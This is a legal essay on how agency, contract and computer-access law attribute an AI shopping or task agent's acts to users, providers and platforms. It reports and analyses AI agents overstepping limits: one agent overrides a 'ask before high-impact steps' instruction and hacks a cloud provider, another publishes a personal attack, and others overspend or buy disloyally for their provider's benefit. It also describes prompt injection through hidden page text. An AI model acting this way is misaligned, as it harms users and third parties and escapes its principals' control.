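# Who Counts as the Actor When an AI Agent Acts for a User

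## What an AI agent does for a user, and who the parties are

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account, a payment card or a code terminal. It sends a reply that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. Companies already sell agents that shop, write and run code, answer customers and manage calendars, and users give them goals rather than commands. For example, a user asks for a flight home before Thursday, and the agent works out which sites to open, which fare to take and which card to charge.

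The agent will take some of those steps without anyone having chosen them in advance. If one of them creates a debt or injures a stranger, a court has to connect it with a person, and judges have no single rule for doing so. Agency law, contract law, computer-access law, the statutes that shield online intermediaries and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) each have their own test, and the person a judge identifies may depend on which test the judge applies.

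In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A broker who sells a client's house is one example. An AI agent, such as a shopping program, is not a legal agent in the United States, because American agency law classes programs as instruments of the people who use them, as Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*.

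### One pass through the loop

Suppose Ana installs a shopping agent, connects her email and a payment card to it, and tells it to buy a coffee machine for under $200.

The product first assembles a text. It starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company behind the product wrote in advance. These instructions list the available tools and may set out when the agent should ask for approval. Ana's sentence follows. The AI model, a large language model, takes this text as input and produces more text, which can be a tool call. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, such as to open an address, click a button or run code. The model only writes this request. Ordinary software around it, which Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* calls the harness, passes the request to the browser or another tool and collects the result, such as a page of search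 results or an error message. The harness adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer version. This cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message to Ana instead of another tool call, or until the harness stops the cycle.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the same process as a timeline that runs from an instruction, to a breakdown into subgoals, to a series of tool calls and revised plans. At any point, the process can depart from what the user meant, what the developer expected, or both. Ana wrote the goal and a price limit, and the company wrote the standing instructions. The model generated the rest, and the harness may have carried it out before Ana or the company looked at it.

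Outsiders also write part of the text an agent reads. A web page that the agent opens goes into the same stream as Ana's instruction, and current models do not reliably keep the two apart, as Educated Guesswork explains. A hotel owner could hide a line of text in a photograph on a booking site so that agents pick that hotel. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and no complete defence exists. Outsiders can also ask the agent directly for what they want. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe agents that handed over 124 emails, which included bank details and medical records, after someone other than their owner presented the request as urgent.

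### Where the parts run

The loop can be spread over several machines, and some legal rules turn on which machine does what.

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, does much of its work on the user's computer. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping on Amazon.com, so the court record describes the arrangement in detail. The browser on the user's computer loads the Amazon page. According to the appeal ruling, as excerpted by the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Comet's assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next move. The assistant then performs that move in the user's browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) highlights in the court's reasoning.

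OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, by contrast, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI supplies, so OpenAI's machine, not the user's, contacts the shop. Wu expects more products to work this way, and for that reason objects to any legal test that depends on where the agent runs. Ana would type the same sentence into either product and get the same coffee machine. The objection is persuasive as policy, but the browser's location has already helped to decide one appeal.

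Part of the process may also run on the platform, the website or online service where the agent acts. Wu gives the example of Shopify, which lets AI agents find products and complete a checkout on Shopify's infrastructure. Wherever the browser runs, the site may have trouble distinguishing the agent from the user. If the agent shares Ana's cookies, the small files that keep her signed in, the shop's server receives requests from Ana's account, in Ana's session. Educated Guesswork describes such an agent as "basically the user", but that description concerns network traffic and does not settle the legal question.

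### The people around the agent

Ana is the user, the person who gives the AI agent its task. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and the agent provider is the company that built the product around it. Often one company is both, and "developer" then refers to that company. A deployer is a business that runs an AI agent in its own dealings with others, such as a retailer whose support agent grants refunds. Third parties are people who are affected by the agent's actions but neither use nor build it.

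IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a working group of lawyers, divides the field more finely, with separate entries for firms that supply tools or coordinate multi-step workflows. Its most useful exercise is to ask what each party can control. Fitted to Ana's case, the answers look roughly like this:

| Party | In Ana's case | What the party controls | What lies outside its control or view |
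|---|---|---|---|
| User | Ana | The goal, the spending limit, the accounts she connects, any approvals | The model's training and the system prompt |
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Training, refusals, safety tests | What Ana asks for, and what other firms build on the model |
| Agent provider | The company whose product Ana installed | The system prompt, the tools, approval screens | The model's training, if another firm did it |
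| Deployer | The shop, if its own support agent answers Ana's | That agent's permissions, uses and supervision | The design of the system it bought |
| Platform | The shop's website | Terms of use, technical blocks, account closures | What Ana told her agent |
| Third party | The shop's other customers | Very little | Nearly everything |

The same company can belong in more than one row. Amazon is the platform in its dispute with Perplexity, but Wu notes that it also runs "Buy for Me", an agent that completes purchases on other retailers' sites. A harder problem is that different parties hold the knowledge and the control. IMDA observes that the model developer shapes the agent's general behaviour with little idea of how people will use it. Those closer to the task know more about its risks but can do less about the model.

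The user's position is weaker than the phrase "her agent" suggests. Cheong and colleagues cite an experiment on 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Some promoted payday loans when a system prompt instructed them to. If Ana's agent had been given such a prompt, she would have seen the recommendation but had no way to see the instruction behind it.

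### The software is not a legal person

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights, owe duties and appear in court as a party. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems currently are not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, so anyone seeking redress has to find a person who is responsible for it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes non-binding statements of English law on new technology, started from the same premise in July 2026. The Singapore working group also started from this premise.

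American judges have considered the point less often. In the Amazon appeal, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that almost no case law existed on how to attribute responsibility for AI agents. It called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026) and limited its ruling to one kind of computer-access claim. Some state legislatures have gone further. Idaho passed a law denying AI legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In March 2026, Oklahoma's House approved a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2. Ohio's pending bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood.

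Legislatures and courts decide what counts as a legal person, and the Law Commission notes that they have included temples in India and a river in New Zealand. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of a new legal category for robots, but experts objected in an open letter and the idea went no further. The argument for making AI systems legal persons is that it would give people a defendant to sue when they can find no other. The Law Commission warns that developers could use the systems to shield themselves from liability. It also notes the difficulty of giving a system its own money so that a judgment against it would be worth something. Cheong and colleagues add that the threat of a lawsuit cannot make an AI agent careful, because the agent has no assets, reputation or liberty to lose.

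Currently, a court must trace each act of an AI agent to a person or to nobody. The second outcome is a real possibility, and lawyers call it a liability gap. The Law Commission is sensibly not alarmed by this, since people often suffer losses for which no one has to pay, and a gap needs filling only if leaving the loss with the victim defeats the purpose of the rule in question. California has ruled out one route to such a gap. Yao notes that under the state's statute AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot use the system's autonomous operation by itself as a defence.

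### Whose act, who is liable, who pays

Discussions of AI agents tend to use "responsible" for three separate things. The first is attribution, the legal step of treating an act as a particular person's act. The second is liability, which is whether that person broke a duty or made a binding promise and must answer for it. The third is who ultimately bears the financial loss.

An example from the Law Commission shows how an act can be attributed to a company without the company being guilty of a crime. A company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system sends them false statements that no employee has read. Even if a court accepts that the company made those statements, the relevant English offence also requires that the company knew they were false or was reckless about it, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove either.

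In negligence, a claimant does not have to show that the agent's act was the defendant's act. The claim is about the defendant's own earlier conduct, such as releasing a product without adequate tests or leaving it unsupervised. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Its makers would struggle to argue that such an injury was unforeseeable, but they would not be liable if they had taken all reasonable precautions. The court could decide this without treating the robot's act as theirs.

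Who bears the loss also depends on how liability is shared, what the contracts say and whether the defendant can pay. IMDA considers a scheme in which a victim could claim the whole loss from any one of several companies, which would then recover shares from the others in contribution proceedings. Contracts also shift losses. Solicitors Journal mentions warranties, indemnities (promises to cover another's losses) and clauses that limit liability. An agent provider's terms may make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. Such terms bind the user who accepted them but generally don't affect a third party's claim. Insurance may cover the damages, or the defendant may be bankrupt, leaving the victim to bear the loss despite winning the case.

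### What happens to Ana

Ana asks for a coffee machine for under $200 and goes to bed. By morning five things have gone wrong.

The agent has bought a machine for $900. The case is awkward because Ana did authorise a purchase. Something similar has already happened. Yao retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

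The agent also shopped on a site whose terms ban AI agents. Ana has an account there and is allowed to shop there herself. She never told the agent which shops to visit, and she has not read the terms.

Along the way, the agent has emailed the seller's other customers and falsely told them that the seller passes off used machines as new. Ana gave the agent access to her email but did not tell it to write to anyone. Yao has a real counterpart here too. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of open-source software reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had given it wide freedom to post and reportedly did not review the article before it was published.

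To compare models, the agent has copied a copyrighted repair manual. Depending on the agent product, the file is now stored on Ana's laptop or the provider's servers.

Last, it has broken into the shop's internal price database, apparently in search of a discount. Nothing in Ana's instruction suggested doing this. IMDA's working group spent much of its time on a very similar hypothetical case. A user called Alice asks her assistant to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The document with her details is offline, so the assistant hacks the cloud company that stores it, exposing other customers' files in the process. Alice had told it to ask her before any high-impact step. In its written reasoning, the assistant acknowledges this instruction but sets it aside because she is asleep and the class may fill up. The group considered the model developer, the toolmaker, the agent provider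 and Alice in turn, and conceded that the break-in might have occurred even if all of them had taken reasonable care.

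## Agency law: whose authority the agent exercises

Agency law grew out of disputes in which one person sent another to buy something and got the wrong item at the wrong price, so the $900 coffee machine is a natural place to start. American courts take most of the rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not a statute, but courts often adopt its wording.

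The rules assume that the agent is a human or a company, and they are easier to follow with a human example before turning to software. Suppose Ana had asked her neighbour Ben to buy the machine for under $200.

### When the agent is a person

A court would first check whether Ben was Ana's legal agent. Under section 1.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), Ana must show that she wants Ben to act for her and under her control, and Ben must agree. They don't need a contract. Control here means a right of control, which Ana keeps even if she never uses it. For example, she can ring Ben in the shop and tell him to come home. She also doesn't have to direct every part of his work. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, quotes an official comment that someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control his professional judgment.

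Ben has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what Ana has said or done, that she wants him to do what he is about to do. This can include steps she never mentioned. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss does not name a courier, and the assistant picks one that charges $150 when others charge $100 and $75. Because the job was urgent and the boss gave no direction, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose that courier. Ana, however, told Ben to spend under $200, so he cannot reasonably believe that she wants him to spend $900.

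Ana may still be bound by the deal. Apparent authority protects a seller who reasonably believes that Ben is authorized to buy for her, as long as that belief traces to something Ana did. If she had told the shop that Ben does her buying, without mentioning the limit, the shop could hold her to the $900. Ben's own assurances to the shop would not be enough.

Ana can also adopt the purchase afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it gives an unauthorised act the same effect as an authorised one. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires the principal to consciously decide to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events. If Ana reads the receipt and decides to keep the machine, she has probably ratified the purchase, but she has not ratified it if she never opens the receipt. In a case about advertising text messages that the American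 Law Institute reports, the Ninth Circuit applied the rule that nobody can ratify the act of someone who neither was their agent nor claimed to be.

The rules so far concern Ana and the shop, but others apply between Ana and Ben. Ben must act loyally for Ana's benefit, stay within his authority and follow her lawful instructions. He may take a commission from the shop only if he tells Ana the material facts and she then agrees to that deal or to a specified type of deal. If he oversteps, he has to pay. *AI Agents and the Law*, an earlier paper by Riedl and Desai (2025), gives the example of an agent who spends $150 against a $100 limit and owes the extra $50. By the same calculation, Ben owes about $700.

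### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

If the shopping agent takes Ben's place, the procedure stops at its first step, because a legal agent has to be a person. Under an official comment to section 1.04, programs are "at present" only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, traces this rule to the Restatement's definition of a person, which excludes anything that cannot hold rights and owe duties, including animals and inanimate objects. The drafters' notes also cite an article on electronic agents for the point that a programmed machine has no will of its own and only follows its programming.

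Powell emphasises the words "at present". Powell thinks the drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and that agency law should recognise systems as persons if they can plan and cope with unexpected events. Today's AI agents make the remark about following programming look dated, but the main reason still stands. A guard dog has purposes and makes decisions, yet it cannot be sued. A program likewise lacks legal capacity, and will not acquire it by becoming more capable.

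### The tool reading and the analogy reading

Lawyers have read the instrumentality rule in two ways. The first, the tool reading, takes the rule literally. Ana used a program to shop, as she might have used a keyboard, so whatever the program did for her, she did. On this reading, the question of authority never comes up, because no one else acted on her behalf.

The other view is that courts should borrow agency law's rules on authority and loyalty even though software can neither consent nor owe a duty. Wu takes this view of access to websites. Gervais and Nay apply it more broadly, according to the law firm Jones Walker. They call AI systems "phantom" agents and would let courts attribute the systems' conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users without making the software a legal person.

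For most errands, this analogy reading gives the same result as the tool reading. If the agent buys a machine for $180, Ana has bought a machine. The two readings can also agree when the agent overspends. If the shop in the $900 purchase doesn't know Ana's limit, she is the buyer on the tool reading, much as if she had clicked on the wrong machine herself.

On the analogy reading, the agent had no actual authority, so the shop needs another basis for holding Ana to the deal. The shop may not have known that an agent was involved, since the order came from Ana's own account. The closest rule in the Restatement is section 2.06, which covers undisclosed principals, people whose agents deal with a seller without revealing that they are acting for someone else. Such a principal cannot rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than a seller would reasonably have expected.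 Ana's $200 ceiling is an instruction of this kind, so a court could well hold her to the deal on this reading too.

Now suppose the shop knew, perhaps because Ana's agent mentioned its budget while asking about stock, or because the shop had hidden text on its page telling visiting agents to ignore price limits. In either case the shop cannot reasonably believe that Ana approved $900, so on the analogy reading the sale does not bind her. On the tool reading the purchase is still her own act, and she has to use contract law's rules on mistake or fraud to escape it. The analogy reading is better here because it makes the seller's knowledge relevant from the start.

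Apparent authority is easier to apply to software than actual authority, because it depends on what Ana did and what the shop believed. Section 2.03 also covers "an agent or other actor", so a court could apply the rule without pretending that the software agreed to anything. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, so a court would have to ask instead what a reasonable person would have understood from the same prompt. That is simple enough when the user has named a price, but harder when they haven't. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, and after an outbreak of bird flu even a human shopper might not know whether to pay that much or buy none.

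Ratification is hard to apply on either reading. On the tool reading, Ana has nothing to ratify because the act was hers from the start. On the analogy reading, the actor was never a legal agent, so the shop would have to argue that a message signed "Ana's assistant" counts as a claim to be one.

The analogy is weakest over money. Ben owes Ana about $700, and the prospect of owing it helps keep him careful. No such prospect restrains the shopping agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. But according to Desai and Riedl, Kolt also concludes that the law's ways of disciplining human agents have no simple counterpart for software. So if the shop can keep the $900, Ana bears the loss on both readings unless she can recover it from a company.

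### Agency law as a specification for engineers

Desai, a professor of business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, want to use agency law outside the courtroom. They think applying its rules directly to programs would be a mistake, partly because that could lead to legal personhood for software and the liability shield that the Law Commission warns about. Air Canada tried to use a similar shield after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

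Their alternative is to read agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet that lawyers have compiled from long experience with human agents. Engineers would design software to satisfy it. Parts of the list are easier to satisfy with software than with people. For example, a developer can build a program that reports every purchase, which a human agent could choose not to do. Developers can also build limits on authority into an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, so that the receiving system rejects any request outside those limits.

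Desai and Riedl find that current practice neglects two items on the list, loyalty and disclosure. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an agent can be all three, as developers define them, and still be disloyal. In the 2025 paper, Desai and Riedl imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Disclosure protects the seller, who needs to know that there is a principal, and who it is, to judge whether the buyer can pay.

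The $450 purchase strongly supports their approach, because the agent stayed within its instructions and a court that looked only at authority would find nothing wrong. Their confidence in technical limits is less convincing. It rests partly on the claim that an agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation, but Perplexity's Comet shopped on Amazon through its users' own browsers while Amazon objected. A limit's reliability also depends on where the developer puts it. A $200 ceiling in the payment tool will stop a $900 charge, but the model may disregard the same ceiling if it appears only in the prompt.

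Desai and Riedl's proposal also leaves the judge's problem unsolved, because they class it as soft law, meaning expectations that governments do not directly enforce. If a developer never builds loyalty into its agent, Ana cannot use the specification as grounds to sue.

### The companies behind the agent

The company that had the deal with the $450 seller is neither the user nor the software. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law has no adequate way to deal with such a company. Lee's "shadow principals" are the developers that design, build and market an AI agent and have persistent, extensive and mostly hidden influence over it while it supposedly acts for the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the phrase a few months earlier and also applied it to platform providers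 and advertisers.

Unlike an ordinary principal, who gives directions and answers for the result, a shadow principal can influence the result without answering for it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on developers that would protect users and third parties. Lee would rework agency law to reach developers rather than abandon it.

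The best reply is that Lee may have given the company the wrong role. Ana typed her request into a company's product, and the company, unlike the software, can owe duties and pay damages. A court could therefore treat the company as her legal agent and the software as the company's instrument. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) sketches this arrangement, with the customer as principal and the provider as the legal agent, liable under agency law. The $450 purchase would then be an ordinary case of disloyalty, because a legal agent may not take a benefit from the seller without the principal's informed consent. A vague clause in the terms of service would probably not count as consent to a specified type of deal.

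Providers will answer that they licensed a tool and never agreed to act for anyone, and they will probably write this into their terms. But as Chang points out, under section 1.02 a court looks at whether the elements of agency are present in fact, whatever label the parties use. The court would still have to find that the company agreed to act on Ana's behalf and under her control, which is easier to imagine of a company that runs the whole errand on its own servers than of one that sells her a program for her laptop. Lee's objection still largely holds against the second company. The reply also does little to address influence that involves no conflict of interest, such as training that happens to make an agent spend readily and hesitate to check with the user.

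The Restatement has rules for agents who appoint subagents, and for several principals who share an agent. Cheong and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that AI agents break the two-party structure of agency law because the company that trains the model, the host, the application developer and the user all shape a single agent's behaviour. If Ana's provider is her legal agent and appoints another company to handle the checkout, that company is a subagent, and the provider is responsible to Ana for its conduct. An agent who acts for both the buyer and the seller must tell each of them so, along with any other facts that would reasonably affect their judgment.

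All of these rules, however, require that someone has agreed to act for someone else. A firm that trained a model and sells access to other businesses has not agreed to do anything for Ana. It looks more like a supplier of parts, and people suing a supplier usually claim negligence or product liability. The reply therefore works for companies that carry out part of the errand but not for one that only made the model.

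Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* would leave these questions to agency law, "updated iteratively", arguing that nobody can design a complete framework from scratch. That approach is reasonable but slow. The best-known lawsuit over whether a software company can be a legal agent began in February 2023, and the parties are still arguing about who may join it.

### Mobley v. Workday

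Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. According to Chang's account, every company rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

Mobley could sue Workday itself because Title VII, the main federal statute against discrimination at work, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The statutes on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. Agency law normally makes the principal liable for an agent's acts, but under these statutes the agent is liable too, so Mobley needed to show only that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday.

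On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in Northern California allowed that theory to go forward. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" (Seyfarth, *Mobley v. Workday*, 2024) and the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group. Lin wrote that, on the facts Mobley alleged, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes her warning that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could "gut" anti-discrimination law.

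Lin treated Workday, not the software, as the legal agent. Workday is a company that can consent, owe duties and pay, so her reasoning does not change the instrumentality rule.

Control was the difficult element. Employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise them as they run, so on a formal view Workday looks like an independent contractor. Chang argues that employers keep the right of control even though they hand over the moment-to-moment screening, because they can switch features off, reconfigure them, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. Chang calls this "functional control inversion", a term Lin did not use.

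Ana has similar powers over her shopping agent, since she can stop it or disconnect her card. But if the power to stop a service were enough to establish control, every customer of every software service would control its vendor. Chang's second condition limits the theory more, because it requires the vendor to take a substantive part in the decision, which a company that merely supplies a database does not do. In this respect, a product that chooses Ana's coffee machine seems closer to Workday's tools than to a database. The comparison is limited, because Workday's tools score and rank applications and do not carry out a task over several steps, and because no statute makes "any agent" of a shopper liable.

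Workday has also argued that part of the case rests on outdated law. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal regulators' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, and in January 2025 the regulator for employment discrimination withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Workday has cited the Supreme Court's ruling to challenge Mobley's age claim. Chang expects others to extend the argument to the agent theory and thinks it should fail there. Under a 1992 Supreme Court decision, a term such as "agent" that Congress leaves undefined keeps its common-law meaning, which Chang takes from the Restatement.

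The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group of older applicants, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 she extended the group to applicants screened with features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 a judge kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

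According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday used the latest filings, dated November 10, 2026, to oppose the plaintiffs' request for wider classes and to ask Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people in that group. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not yet decided whether Workday was in fact any employer's agent, or whether its software discriminated against anyone.

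Workday argues that because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If Lin accepts this, software companies could still be legal agents in principle, but applicants might have to prove it separately for each of the thousands of jobs at issue.

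## Contracts and payments: who is bound when the agent buys

A court can hold Ana to a purchase without deciding whether anyone was a legal agent, which Judge Lin must decide in the Workday case. Contract law has its own rules for orders that a computer places, and under them it is fairly clear whether Ana has a contract for the $900 coffee machine. Whether she can get out of it and who loses the money if the shop won't refund her depend on facts she may not know when she wakes up.

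### How a contract forms with nobody looking

A sale needs an offer and an acceptance, and lawyers often describe the result as a meeting of minds. The shop's server and Ana's agent exchange a few messages at three in the morning, with no person at either end. Ana could argue that she never agreed to pay $900, because she was asleep at the time.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, or UETA (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), ruled that argument out. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Section 14 also covers a human who deals with a machine, such as a customer ordering a book from a website. According to an official comment,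 the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". On this view, Ana agreed to buy when she connected her card and typed her request.

UETA is a model text and has force only where a legislature enacts it. Every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, follows the model almost word for word.

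The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. Under its section on electronic agents, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not explain when an action is attributable, so E-SIGN removes one objection to Ana's contract, but other law must determine whether the agent's action is attributable to her. The federal definition of an electronic agent, which OpenJurist reproduces, covers only actions that no individual reviews "at the time". If Ana had approved the order on her phone, she would have been the buyer herself.

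Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The shop can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a password check worked. According to a comment on the section, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent, which the drafters call her tool. They wanted orders to be ascribed to "the person operating or programing the machine" rather than to the machine.

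In 1999 that phrase usually described a single business. One of the drafters' examples is a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier when stock information falls within preset limits. Ana operates her agent, but a company programmed it, and the phrase could refer to either. It most naturally refers to Ana, since the order was placed in her name, on her card and for her kitchen. The drafters also wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results.

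Ana's best reply is that the drafters had preset limits in mind, and her agent broke the only limit she set. They also foresaw software that could "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. That suggestion would let a judge depart from the tool rule, but the drafters gave no guidance on what to do instead. I expect most judges to stay with the rule, because the shop saw an ordinary order and had no way to see the $200 limit.

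### Undoing a mistaken order

UETA has an error rule in section 10, but it covers mistakes people make themselves when dealing with someone else's automated system. If Ana had shopped by hand and typed 10 machines instead of 1, she could cancel as long as the site gave her no chance to catch the error. She would have to tell the shop promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have used them. Shops can avoid the rule by adding a confirmation screen, as the drafters hoped they would.

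None of this helps with the $900 machine, because Ana typed the right number and her own agent went wrong. The drafters call that a "system error" and leave it to the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching it.

Under that law, an American court can release one mistaken party from a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal and seriously hurt her, and if she did not bear the risk of it. She must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. If the shop regularly sells this machine for $900, it had no reason to suspect a mistake. It could also argue that Ana took the risk when she gave her card to a program she knew could misread instructions. She would probably lose, though her case would be much stronger if the shop had known about the $200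 limit.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide to each article. Unlike UETA, the Model Law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which may respond differently to the same input. Article 5 prevents a court from denying a contract's validity solely because no human reviewed it.

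Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The guide lists facts that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Ana did not build the agent, but she set the task and would have got the coffee machine. The model law leaves open any claim she has against the company that supplied the agent.

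Article 8 covers the unexpected $900 order. Its drafters disagreed about whether such a rule was needed, so countries can leave it out. Where it applies, the shop cannot rely on the order if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew or should have known that she did not expect it. Under the guide, the first condition is objective, so a court could consider what the provider had told her about the agent's errors. Not knowing the price is therefore not enough to release Ana from the order, and even a bizarre order binds her if it looked normal to the shop. The parties can agree to exclude the article, and a shop could try to do so in its terms.

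Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, gives a more generous account of European law, in which the user is bound only within the authority she gave. If the agent exceeds clear instructions, the purchase generally does not bind her unless apparent authority protects the seller, and any dispute over the loss moves to the company that supplied the tool. This would put even a blameless shop at risk. But Rida also calls the agent a technical means of expressing the user's will. If a European court adopted this version of the tool reading, Ana might have to rely on the doctrine of mistake.

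### Quoine v. B2C2: what the programmer knew

The most useful judgment on a bad deal between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, continually offering to buy and sell so that others could trade. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own pricing program, which then lost its connection to outside markets, and the exchange ran short of offers. Quoine's system flagged two customers who had borrowed the currency ether as people who might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

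The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades at roughly 250 times that rate, receiving about 3,092 bitcoin instead of around 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

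Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Neither B2C2 nor the two customers knew about the trades beforehand, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmer, Boonen, and asked whether, when he set the price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit that. Anything he learned between then and the trades would also have counted. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown the morning after the trades, but the contracts already existed by then. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

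Jonathan Mance dissented. He pointed out that any human trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody else had come to depend on them and they were easy to reverse. His view is closer to how most people would judge the case. The majority answered that traders who choose to deal through programs, without reserving a chance to review the result, have accepted what the programs do.

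The majority confined their method to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A judge can trace such an output to a programmer's choice, but no programmer chose $900 for Ana. Solicitors Journal also notes this limit on the ruling and finds no case directly on AI agents.

The ruling may still be usable, because the unpredictable program is on Ana's side and the question is what the shop knew. If the shop's checkout works from a fixed price list, a court can ask what the person who set the price knew. A regular price of $900 suggests nothing improper, but hidden instructions for agents to ignore price limits would show that the shop was planning for this mistake.

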